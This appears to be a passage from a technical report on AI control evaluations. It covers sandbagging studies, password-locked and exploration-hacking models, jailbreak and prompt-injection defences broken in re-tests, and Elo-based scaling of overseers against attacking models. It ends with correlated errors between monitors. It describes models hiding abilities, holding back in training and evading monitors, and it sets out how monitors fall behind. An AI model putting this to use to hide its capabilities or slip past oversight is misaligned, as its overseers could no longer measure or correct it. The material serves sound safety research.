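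Srivastava's most pessimistic result shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, someone could build a model that misbehaves on every real input but that no evaluator with realistic computing power could tell from a safe one. Whoever supplies the real inputs must hold a secret key, so the result shows what is possible in principle and is not evidence about existing models.

Evaluators who read the model's internal activity don't have to wait for a trigger, but they need samples from real use and a detector of known accuracy. If the detector is right 90 per cent of the time both on triggers and on other inputs, about 62,000 samples are enough, by Srivastava's formula, to estimate the risk to within 5 points with 95 per cent confidence. The detector's accuracy is itself hard to measure, because nobody has a supply of confirmed triggers from a model that hides them.

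### Recovering hidden ability

These limits apply when the model is left unchanged. Evaluators can also change the model, usually by training it further, and see whether its scores rise. Researchers test such methods on models in which they have hidden an ability, so they know what the methods should find.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tasks unless they received a password. The other team had to work out which models were sandbagging. After 160 hours without being able to train the models, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly, and the only model it recommended for use was a sandbagger. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

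Training worked much better than that score suggests. The investigators repeatedly trained the suspect model on a single correct solution that a stronger model had written for a task. This recovered all the hidden ability in both sandbagging models. For one of them, the researchers confirmed this only after the contest because the team had run out of time. Training on different tasks helped with the model that sandbagged broadly but not with the one that sandbagged selectively. Training models not to refuse requests had no effect on either.

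The method was less good at identifying which models had been sandbagging, because it sometimes improved honest models too. One honest model gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions. This matters less for a comparison with the red team, because the evaluators need to know how well the model can perform, not whether it was hiding the ability or had never had a good example to learn from. On hacking tasks, training raised one sandbagger's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. If the estimate from training is too high, it errs on the safe side for this comparison.

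Whether training restores a hidden ability can depend on the type of training. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained a model to do badly on biology questions labelled as a test. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever succeeds among a model's own attempts, failed to restore the ability. Supervised training, which uses examples of correct work, raised its accuracy from 80 to 98 per cent in ten steps. A similar model passed about 20 per cent of checks on programming tasks when given its cue to do badly, and 65 per cent otherwise. Training on good solutions from a smaller model closed that gap in about 100 steps, which is encouraging for evaluators who have only a weaker model to supply the examples.

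Other methods need no correct examples. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes one, tested on four models instructed to answer general-knowledge questions wrongly. The researchers switched off a small share of each model's attention heads, the components that carry information between words, choosing those whose links to related heads weakened most when the model was sandbagging. This recovered more of the lost accuracy than switching off random heads, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly. But the researchers chose the heads by comparing each model's honest and dishonest states, and evaluators who suspect a model of sandbagging don't know which of its answers are honest.

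Adding random noise to a model can also reveal hidden ability. Mahran discusses a 2025 study by Tice and colleagues, who added noise to the internal settings of models instructed to underperform. Scores rose in all 17 combinations of model and test, whereas noise normally makes a model worse. The score of Jang and colleagues' programming model also rose at moderate levels of noise, then collapsed at higher levels. Noise probably disrupts the habit of underperforming more easily than the skill it hides.

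Together, these results make supervised training the best available check, but it is unclear how well it would work on a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than such a model. They also tested only two sandbaggers in the main contest, both built from the same original model. The researchers knew the correct answers in all these experiments.

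### Whether sandbagging would serve a model's purposes

Evaluators could worry less about hidden ability if a hostile model had nothing to gain from hiding it. Anthropic made this kind of argument about Claude Opus 4 in its 2025 report on the risk of sabotage. The model often made clear errors on long tasks, and Anthropic considered whether it might be making them on purpose. Anthropic thought that faking errors was unlikely to serve most strategic aims, because a model that seems unreliable gets less work and less freedom, and so has fewer opportunities for sabotage.

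METR disagreed, arguing that a hostile model might want to hide its capabilities from its developers, or mislead them about the longer-term trend, while it waited for a more powerful successor or a better opportunity. METR also found too little detail to support Anthropic's claim that its reliability training would have made sandbagging very difficult. If that training used mostly short tasks, a model could still sandbag on long ones. METR rated both points as minor and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the model was very low.

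Anthropic's argument is stronger against general underperformance than against selective underperformance. A model that seems bad at everything will be given less work, but a model that hides only its skill at deceiving monitors, which is the skill that matters most in a control evaluation, can remain very useful and may even be given more freedom because it looks safe.

Jang and colleagues told leading models that they were in training and that showing dangerous abilities would lead to shutdown or retraining. With only minimal information about their situation, the models rarely held back to influence the training. When they instead found the information in files while working on a task, an AI judge classified 18 to 23 per cent of their responses as holding back for this reason. In many more responses, the models reasoned about the training without acting on it. The situations were staged,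 so these percentages are a poor guide to how often models would hold back in practice.

### How far a clean test should shift the odds

Evaluators might try to avoid the problem by showing that the model isn't hostile. They would put it in many tempting situations and see whether it misbehaves. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that finding no misbehavior in such tests would not be strong enough evidence that the model isn't hostile.

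Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its model is scheming, meaning that it is deliberately trying to subvert the safeguards. The company wants a test that would block 95 per cent of schemers but only 10 per cent of other models. Schemers would then pass 5 per cent of the time and other models 90 per cent, so other models would be 18 times as likely to pass. Redwood Research rounds this to 20. It thinks behavioural tests might achieve a factor of 2, but that even 10 would be really hard.

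| How much likelier a harmless model is to pass | Chance of scheming after a pass |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 11% |
| 9 times | 2.7% |
| 20 times | 1.2% |

The middle row is for a test that is right 90 per cent of the time for either kind of model. One plausible way for the test to fail, with a 10 per cent chance of happening, is enough to keep the factor below 10, and there are several. A schemer might recognise the test, or misbehave too rarely for the test to catch but often enough to cause harm over a much larger number of real tasks. Harmless models also do strange things, which makes the results hard to interpret. If evaluators search harder, they will probably find inputs that make any model behave badly, hostile or not.

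The factors of 2 and 10 are judgements, and a company that started with less suspicion could accept a weaker test. Running more tests of the same kind may not help, because a schemer that recognises the test situations will produce good results on the extra tests too. Redwood Research considers these uncertainties much worse for behavioural testing than for safety cases that rest on inability or control.

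### Attackers who don't need the model's help

A control evaluation can avoid part of the problem by using an attacker other than the untrusted model. This could be a red team of people trying to win, or a separate model that developers have trained to get attacks past the monitor. Neither needs the untrusted model's cooperation, so any real attack they find sets a valid lower bound on V(s, M), whatever the untrusted model may be hiding.

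The developers do need a reason to trust the separate model. A copy of the untrusted model, retrained as an attacker, might deliberately underperform just as the original could. Supervised training on examples of good attacks would make this less likely. An older or smaller model is safer in this respect but may be a worse attacker.

This answers the objection as it applies to the search for attacks. Evaluators must still argue that the search was at least as good as the untrusted model's would have been, using evidence that the model can't easily manipulate. For example, Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute between Claude Opus 4 and its predecessor, which helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability. METR could not check the estimate directly, and such estimates are weak evidence about any particular skill.

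The approach is limited when the untrusted model has abilities that the test's designers lack. Supervised training needs examples of good work. Taylor and colleagues took theirs from a stronger model, but a company testing its best model may not have a stronger one. Jang and colleagues needed only examples from a weaker model because they could check solutions automatically. Evaluators can likewise check whether an attack did its damage and evaded the monitor, even if they couldn't have devised it themselves. But they can't write examples of a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, or count damage they don't notice.

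Suppose the untrusted model can exploit a quirk in how the monitor reads code, and nobody on the red team knows about it. The team searches for a month and finds little. The model, trained on the best attacks the team can supply, does about as well as the team. Both results could be accurate, and the monitor could still miss most of the attacks the model would choose for itself.

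## How earlier security claims fared when attackers improved

Control evaluations date only from late 2023, so nobody has a long record of one monitor facing better and better attackers. But researchers have spent more than a decade breaking defences for image classifiers, and cryptographers have spent far longer breaking one another's ciphers. In both fields, we can compare how strong a defence looked in its first tests with how strong it looked after better attackers tried to break it.

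### Image classifiers

A classifier's robustness is the share of pictures it still labels correctly under the worst alteration an attacker is allowed to make. Testing with any one attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, just as it does for a monitor's catch rate. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) checked how far off the published robustness figures were for nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were said to withstand attackers with full access to the classifier, and none came with a proof.

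Seven of the nine owed their good results to the same flaw: they hindered the usual search for attacks without removing the weaknesses. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks that allowed for this, kept to the limits each paper had set, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Under the new attacks, four of the classifiers got every picture wrong, two got 5 and 9 per cent right, and the last got 55 per cent right. (Three of the papers had proposed combining their defence with another method, and these figures are for the defence alone.)

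The remaining two defences used adversarial training, in which developers create attacks while training the classifier and teach it to label them correctly. They labelled 47 and 15 per cent of the altered pictures correctly. Athalye and colleagues found nothing to contradict the claims made for the better one, but its accuracy was still far below the roughly 95 per cent that an ordinary classifier achieves on unaltered pictures.

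The next year, Carlini and colleagues published rules for such tests, observing that other researchers quickly found faults in most papers that proposed a defence. As in control evaluations, testers should assume that the attacker knows the defence. Defenders may keep only a small secret, such as an encryption key, that they can replace easily and an attacker can't work out by querying the system. Testing against attackers who don't know about the defence is a bare minimum and gives no reason to expect it to survive later attacks. Once designers have finished a defence, they should try as hard as they can to break it.

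Standard attacks could also be misleading when a defence had no such flaw. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, studied classifiers trained to resist small changes to each pixel. When the attacker was limited instead by the total change across the image, the best standard attacks made these classifiers look more robust than they were, sometimes by a large margin. Most of the evaluations that Zimmermann and colleagues tested with positive controls in 2022 failed the test.

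### Defences for language models

Researchers then made the same mistakes with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences. In the re-tests, the rate was above 90 per cent for most of the 12.

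| Defence | Earlier attack success | Attack success in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching (changes to the prompt) | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign (further training) | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel (a hidden check) | near zero | every attack got past it |

Part of the gap came from weak first tests. Most defenders had used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues call this situation "strictly worse" than the one in image classification a decade earlier. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and gave it large amounts of computing power. The new figures are therefore lower bounds on what well-equipped attackers can achieve, and many real attackers would do worse.

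Four of the 12 defences were detectors, separate models that flag suspicious text, and these were the most similar to a trusted monitor. Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of them and 71 per cent against the fourth. Many of the successful attacks looked so ordinary that the detectors could not have caught them without many more false alarms. The comparison with monitors is loose, though, because at least three of the detectors were built on BERT, a much older and smaller kind of language model than a company would use as a monitor, and because the attacker saw the detector's score after every attempt.

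Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. An evaluator who relied on the automated search alone would have missed an attack in nearly a third of these cases. Secrecy helped the defender a little. Against a defence called MELON, the search succeeded 95 per cent of the time with full knowledge of the defence and 76 per cent of the time without being told how it worked.

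### The cost of breaking a cipher

The strength of a cipher is the amount of work required by the most efficient possible attack on it, usually counted in computing steps. Nobody knows what that attack is, so the best known attack sets only an upper limit on the work required. Cryptographers write these amounts as powers of two. Trying every key of a cipher with 128-bit keys takes 2¹²⁸ steps, and lowering the exponent by one halves the work.

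Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) shows how quickly an estimate of the effort an attack requires can drop. HAWK, a candidate for a US government standard, is a digital signature scheme, which is a method for checking who sent a message. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Experts thought that breaking a small version, HAWK-256, would take 2⁶⁴ steps. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found an attack that takes 2³⁸ steps, about 67 million times fewer. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack, but its designers would have to double the key size to restore the intended security, which would remove much of the scheme's appeal.

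The same model improved the best attack of its type on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. This correction is far smaller than HAWK's, as might be expected for a cipher that experts have studied since 2001. The model's first runs found nothing, and it proposed changing the target because it described AES as "the most-studied block cipher in existence". After a researcher sent it a handful of messages asking for a new attack, it found one in about a week. If the researcher had stopped after the first runs, the recorded result would have been that this model found no better attack on AES.

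Anthropic adds that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. A clean result from one of those models would have been accurate but would not have shown what models could do a year later.

### Safety margins and planned retirement

Cipher designers build in a margin against better attacks. Many ciphers scramble a message by repeating the same procedure in rounds. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to find out how many they can break, and designers use more than that. Anthropic's results on three ciphers show how much of the margin was left.

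| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Earlier attack on that version | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | needed 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages | 200–800 times faster, still impractical |
| LEA | 13 of 24 | needed 2⁹⁸ message pairs | under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | needed over 2⁷⁰ message pairs | practical |

The 13-round version of LEA was once far too hard to break, but later became breakable on a desktop computer. The full cipher has 11 more rounds, so its users were unaffected.

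A margin is little help if someone finds a flaw in the mathematics behind the whole scheme. During an earlier US competition for new standards, researchers completely broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop. Standards bodies therefore also plan to retire ciphers before anyone breaks them. The US government is replacing those that a large quantum computer could break, although nobody has built such a machine. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and that new purchases for national security systems must use the replacements from 1 January 2027. One reason to replace ciphers early is that replacing them later does not protect messages already collected. The National Security Agency's advisory of 2 December, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026),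 warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

Three days after that advisory, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, but they have moved up their own switch to replacement cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. According to the statement, the weaknesses are mathematical and "have always existed". People had overestimated how difficult the ciphers were to break, and a better attacker revealed the error.

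In November, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind two of the replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps even against the smallest versions, vastly more than older attacks. CIRG still expects the attack to improve. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and make each scheme quick to replace. It also urges AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Control evaluators need the same details to judge a red team's failure.

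### A hardness assumption that failed

Some claims of difficulty rest on the same unproved assumption, and all of them lose their support if it is false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, introduced in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis is that for some constant c above zero, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps.

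OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another that week. In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent grows roughly as

n × log log n ÷ √(log n),

which is smaller than cn for any fixed c once n is large enough. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two theorists, lists results that had depended on the hypothesis. One was that finding the largest fully connected group in a network takes exponential time. That may still be true, but the old argument no longer supports it.

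People believed such assumptions partly because many researchers had tried and failed to refute them. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old note about a related assumption, which has also since been refuted. The note lists these failures first among the reasons for believing the assumption, but concedes that they are "not mathematical evidence". Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) acknowledged that nobody could be completely confident in a stronger version of the hypothesis, but called a refutation unlikely in the near future. That forecast held for a decade, until both versions were refuted together.

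OpenAI's algorithm does not make 3-SAT easier to solve in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm still tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. So a claim about difficulty in general can be false even though every case anyone will meet is as hard as before.

### What carries over to monitors

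All these first measurements overstated the security of the defences, as an incomplete search for attacks always does, but by very different amounts. Attack success rates against the language-model defences rose from 1 or 2 per cent to 95 or more. For AES, a cipher that experts have long tried to break, the correction made no practical difference. A company therefore can't apply a standard correction to the miss rate its red team measures. A trusted monitor is much more like the language-model defences than like AES, since it is a neural network that few people have tried to beat. It seems prudent to expect that the first published miss rate for a new monitor is too low, perhaps by a lot.

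Safety margins are harder to carry over from cryptography to AI control. A cipher designer can add rounds and estimate how much security each one adds from decades of published attacks on versions with fewer rounds. A company can use a larger model as its monitor or have people review more work, but nobody knows how much more sophisticated an attack would then have to be to succeed.

A closer parallel to the Exponential Time Hypothesis in safety cases is the assumption that the red team attacks at least as well as the untrusted model would. If it turns out to be false, the monitor may still be adequate, but every conclusion that depended on the assumption needs new support, including conclusions about other monitors the same team tested.

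In other respects, a company that monitors an untrusted model is better off than a cipher designer. Anyone can attack a published defence as often as they like without risk, and only the successes matter. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1 in 500 chance of getting past a defence. An attacker with 1,000 attempts then has an 86 per cent chance of finding one that works. An untrusted model that cannot rehearse, and that the company will shut down the first time it is caught, has a 0.2 per cent chance of getting its first attack through. The re-tests of published defences therefore probably overstate what such a model could do. The company's advantage shrinks if the model can practise elsewhere, for instance because the monitor is a publicly available model, or if the company doesn't act on what it catches.

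A company can also replace a monitor much faster than a government can replace a cipher, because software worldwide depends on the old cipher, while a monitor may run only in one company's systems. A quick replacement can make a known attack useless before a model uses it. But people trust a cipher after it has survived years of attacks, and a company that replaces its monitor every few months never builds up such a record.

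Encryption and monitoring also differ in how later progress affects old records. Someone who records encrypted messages today can read them once a better attack exists. With monitoring, the defender keeps the records. An untrusted model cannot go back and disguise last year's work, and the company can have a better monitor read it again, as Anthropic did when a second search of its transcripts found an incident that the first had missed. The harm may already be done by then, but the company at least learns that its earlier estimate of the miss rate was too low.

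## How the balance shifts as monitors and attackers both improve

A company that replaces its monitor may not be able to tell from easy attacks whether the new one is better. Suppose the old monitor misses 1 per cent of easy attacks and the new one misses 0.5 per cent, at the same false-alarm rate. In a test of 200 attacks, the old monitor will miss about two and the new one about one. These counts are so small that the old monitor will do at least as well in the test about 39 per cent of the time.

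Now suppose the company uses harder attacks, of which the old monitor misses 40 per cent and the new one misses 25 per cent. It can expect about 80 misses from the old monitor and 50 from the new one, and the chance that the old monitor does as well as the new one is below 0.1 per cent. The harder set also leaves room to measure later progress, whereas on the easy set no future monitor can beat the new one by more than half a percentage point.

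A test is saturated when nearly everyone who takes it gets nearly full marks. A saturated test gives little idea of how a monitor would cope with harder attacks. Two monitors that each catch 99 per cent of an easy set might catch 75 and 20 per cent of a harder one. A set of attacks that every monitor misses can't rank the monitors either. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 language models on two sets of questions, which they chose partly because leading models did reasonably well on them without saturating them.

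Tests that once distinguished between models stop doing so as the models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure". Evaluators therefore have to keep finding harder attacks, and miss rates on the new attacks can't be compared with miss rates on the old ones. Chess players from different decades are similarly hard to compare because they faced different opponents, and rating systems deal with this by scoring players according to whom they beat.

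### Oversight as a rated game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied chess ratings to oversight. They set up games between an overseer and an attacker, had 14 language models play both roles, and gave each model a separate rating for each role. Under the Elo system used in chess,

overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400)).

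If the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. With a 200-point lead it wins 76 per cent of the time, and with a 400-point lead 91 per cent. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so adding 100 points to every rating doesn't change the win rates.

The formula also shows why saturated tests give imprecise estimates of a monitor's lead. If a monitor catches about half of 200 attacks, one more miss changes its estimated lead by 3 or 4 points. If it misses only one attack, a second miss changes the estimate by about 120 points. If it misses none, the formula gives no finite lead.

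For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. They propose that a model's rating at a particular game depends on its general ability, g, as follows:

- below a level g₁, the rating stays at E₁
- between g₁ and g₂, the rating is E₁ + α(g − g₁)
- above g₂, the rating stays at E₂.

When a model's general ability is below g₁, it is too weak to play the game properly, like a toddler at chess. Above g₂, it plays as well as anyone can, as an adult may at noughts and crosses. Between g₁ and g₂, each point of general ability adds α points at the game. The researchers tested this by having models write programs that played one another at a counting game with a known winning strategy. The ratings followed the three-part pattern, with some deviations among the weaker models.

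### Who gained more from greater ability

The researchers then used four games that resemble oversight more closely. For each game, they fitted lines to the ratings of overseers and attackers and compared their slopes.

| Game | Overseer's task | Overseers' ratings as ability rises | Attackers' ratings as ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | five villagers identify a hidden enemy among them | rise | rise more slowly |
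| Debate | a judge decides which of two debaters is right | rise | stay flat |
| Backdoor Code | a reviewer spots a hidden malicious change in a program | rise slightly | rise steeply |
| Wargames | a monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated story | rise | stay mostly flat |

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to a control evaluation, and the only one in which attackers gained more than overseers. The more capable attackers gained because they wrote working backdoors more often. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those of weaker models. If a company's model can already write working code reliably, further improvement may help it much less than the steep line suggests. The line doesn't show what would happen once models also became better at concealment.

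In Debate and Wargames, more capable attackers did no better than weaker ones. This is consistent with the fact that the worst-case miss rate cannot fall as attackers become more sophisticated, because ratings measure only how particular models performed. Engels and colleagues expected the result in Debate because the two debaters argue against each other. They found similar results on three of four sets of debate questions, but on the fourth neither side's rating changed much.

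The Wargames result is harder to interpret. Models of different abilities used roughly similar strategies, which may be why the stronger ones won no more often. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated every game and decided whether the AI had escaped. Its narration often repeated the same ideas, and one invented scientist appeared in 12 per cent of the transcripts. A better plan may therefore have made little difference to the outcome. The researchers changed the rules to try to reward more capable attackers, but this had little effect.

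Engels and colleagues also estimated the chance of successfully overseeing a model whose general rating is 400 points above the trusted model's. Their estimates were 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 for Mafia, 10.0 for Backdoor Code and 9.4 for Wargames. The Debate figure is barely better than the 50 per cent a judge would get by picking a side at random.

These four estimates assume a chain of oversight in which a trusted model vets a slightly stronger one, which vets a stronger one still. Adding steps makes each one easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the final attacker is 500 points ahead of the trusted model in general ability and 300 ahead at the game, and each point of general ability is worth one point at the game to both sides. A single step succeeds 15 per cent of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 43 per cent of the time and the whole chain succeeds 18 per cent of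 the time. With three, each succeeds 55 per cent of the time, but the whole chain succeeds only 16 per cent of the time. The published estimates use the best number of steps for each game, so a single trusted monitor would do no better than they suggest and might do worse.

The estimates for a 400-point gap also go well beyond the data. The 14 models had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so no game had a gap of more than 274 points, and the estimates depend on the fitted lines staying straight past that point. Engels and colleagues ran most of the games between February and April 2025, and every model they used is now far behind the best.

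They list several other limitations. They told models to deceive instead of training them to, because many were proprietary models that they could not train further. The backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people. Playing an escaping AI in a story is very different from escaping. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect what people like. In a real chain of oversight, a mistake at one step could make later mistakes more likely.

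The Backdoor Code estimates are a poor guide to any real monitor's miss rate, for two reasons. The game's rules don't limit false alarms, so an overseer that flagged every program would win every game. And one rating per role can't describe an overseer that does well against one attacker and badly against another with the same rating. The method is more useful than the estimates, since it separates how good each side is now from how fast it is improving.

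### When one side stops improving

Suppose a monitor leads the untrusted model by 200 points, so it catches 76 per cent of attacks. Over the next few years, both gain 400 points of general ability. Each of these points adds 1 point to the monitor's skill at catching attacks but 1.5 to the untrusted model's skill at hiding them, so the monitor gains 400 points and the untrusted model gains 600. The monitor loses its lead and catches only half of the attacks.

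If the company keeps the old monitor, the attacker still gains 600 points, which leaves the monitor 400 points behind and catching 9 per cent of attacks.

| Gain in general ability | Both sides improve | Only the attacker improves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 100 | 70% | 57% |
| 200 | 64% | 36% |
| 300 | 57% | 19% |
| 400 | 50% | 9% |

If the monitor is not upgraded, the catch rate falls from 76 to 50 per cent once the attacker has gained about 133 points of general ability. If the monitor improves at the same pace as the attacker, the same fall happens only after the attacker has gained 400 points. So a company that upgrades its monitor whenever it upgrades the untrusted model will still catch a smaller share of attacks over time, though the decline is three times slower. To keep the catch rate at 76 per cent, the monitor would have to gain 600 points while the attacker gained 400.

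The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how much attackers gain from greater general ability. If they gain nothing, as in Debate, the old monitor still catches 76 per cent. A company that wants to know how long its monitor will last should therefore test it against several attackers of different general ability, because a single miss rate cannot show how much attackers gain.

### Why a trusted monitor falls behind

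Companies usually can't upgrade the monitor as fast as the model it watches, because they trust the monitor largely for its limited ability. Suppose a company will trust only models with a general rating below 1,300. The gap between its monitor and its best untrusted model will be at least 100 points when the untrusted model reaches 1,400, and at least 400 when it reaches 1,700. The company can narrow the gap only if it finds another reason to trust stronger models. Until then, the column for the old monitor describes the company's position better than the column in which both sides improve.

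Cost also limits how capable the monitor is. The monitor has to read everything the untrusted model writes, so companies have an incentive to use a small, cheap model.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes experiments in which the relative strength of the agent and the monitor affected how accurately the monitor detected misbehaviour. METR also measured the effect of letting the monitor read the agent's reasoning. Extra information like this, or training in oversight, could make a monitor better at detecting misbehaviour without making it more capable in general. In the example, a change that added 150 points to the old monitor's rating would cancel out 100 points of the attacker's general ability. The company would gain time, but the attacker would keep improving.

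A monitor that has fallen behind may also raise more false alarms. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used some models to mark the answers of others. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. Monitoring is a different task, but a weak monitor might similarly rate good work as suspicious because the work is too advanced for it. The company would then have to raise the threshold to keep the number of reviews down, and more attacks would get through.

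### When a second monitor helps

A company with a weak monitor could add a second one and have people review anything that either of them flags. An attack then gets through only if both monitors miss it. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent, and higher if the monitors tend to miss the same attacks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for two models that judge whether the same claims are true. Their example, with error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, works equally well for two monitors.

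| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Share of the better monitor's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | none |

A second monitor that misses 10 per cent of attacks could catch 90 per cent of the attacks the first one misses, or none of them. In terms of Mahran's theory of tests, it helps only if it can distinguish an attack from harmless work where the first monitor cannot.

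Adding a second monitor can make detection worse. Suppose reviewers can handle a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and the two monitors raise false alarms on different pieces of work. If the monitors split that rate equally, each is limited to about half a per cent and needs a higher threshold than it would alone. If the second monitor catches nothing that the first misses, the company would do better to run the first alone at the full 1 per cent.

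The middle rows of the table use correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured among 15 models. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Mixing families reduced shared errors less than this difference suggests. Both models accepted 9.8 per cent of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9 per cent in mixed pairs. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The small drop in correlation hardly mattered because the pairs varied so much in accuracy, with shared errors ranging from 0.5 to 29 per cent. A company choosing a second monitor should probably look first for one with a low miss rate, and only then for one from another developer.

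### How much models share one another's errors

Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than they would by picking at random. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs that were both wrong agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent.

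Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Goel and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accurate models agreeing more often anyway. So if a company replaces both its monitors with better ones, each may miss fewer attacks, but a larger share of the attacks it still misses may also get past the other.

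Goel and colleagues also found that models judge similar models generously. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67 per cent for one of Meta's Llama models. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. The bias remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If monitors behave similarly, a company that uses an older version of its untrusted model as the monitor may get suspicion scores that are too low.

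Research from 2026 suggests these overlaps persist. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that language models also shared errors with a different kind of automated judge. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This is a reason to keep people among the reviewers even if they are no more accurate than a second model.

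Adding more models does little to solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that its panel of nine judges was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. By the same calculation, no number of similar judges could provide more than about 2.6. On one of the study's question sets, the panel's majority vote was right 77.7 per cent of the time, compared with 84.2 per cent for the best single judge.

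*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a better result for panels. Its 21 judges, which included several versions of the same models, were also equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed each of its members. So a panel can be worth using even when its members share many errors, although it adds less than its size suggests.

Majority votes may also understate what several monitors could do, because a company can review work that only one of them flags. On the Colombian questions, the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, and the best single model 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. If monitors behave like these models, nearly every attack might be flagged by at least one of them. But 15 monitors also raise many false alarms, and the company doesn't know in advance which monitor will be right.

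All these figures come from questions and ratings, and nobody in these studies was trying to exploit the shared errors, as an attacker would. A company should therefore measure the overlap on its red team's attacks, by counting how many of the first monitor's misses the second one catches with the pair set to the false-alarm rate it will have in use.

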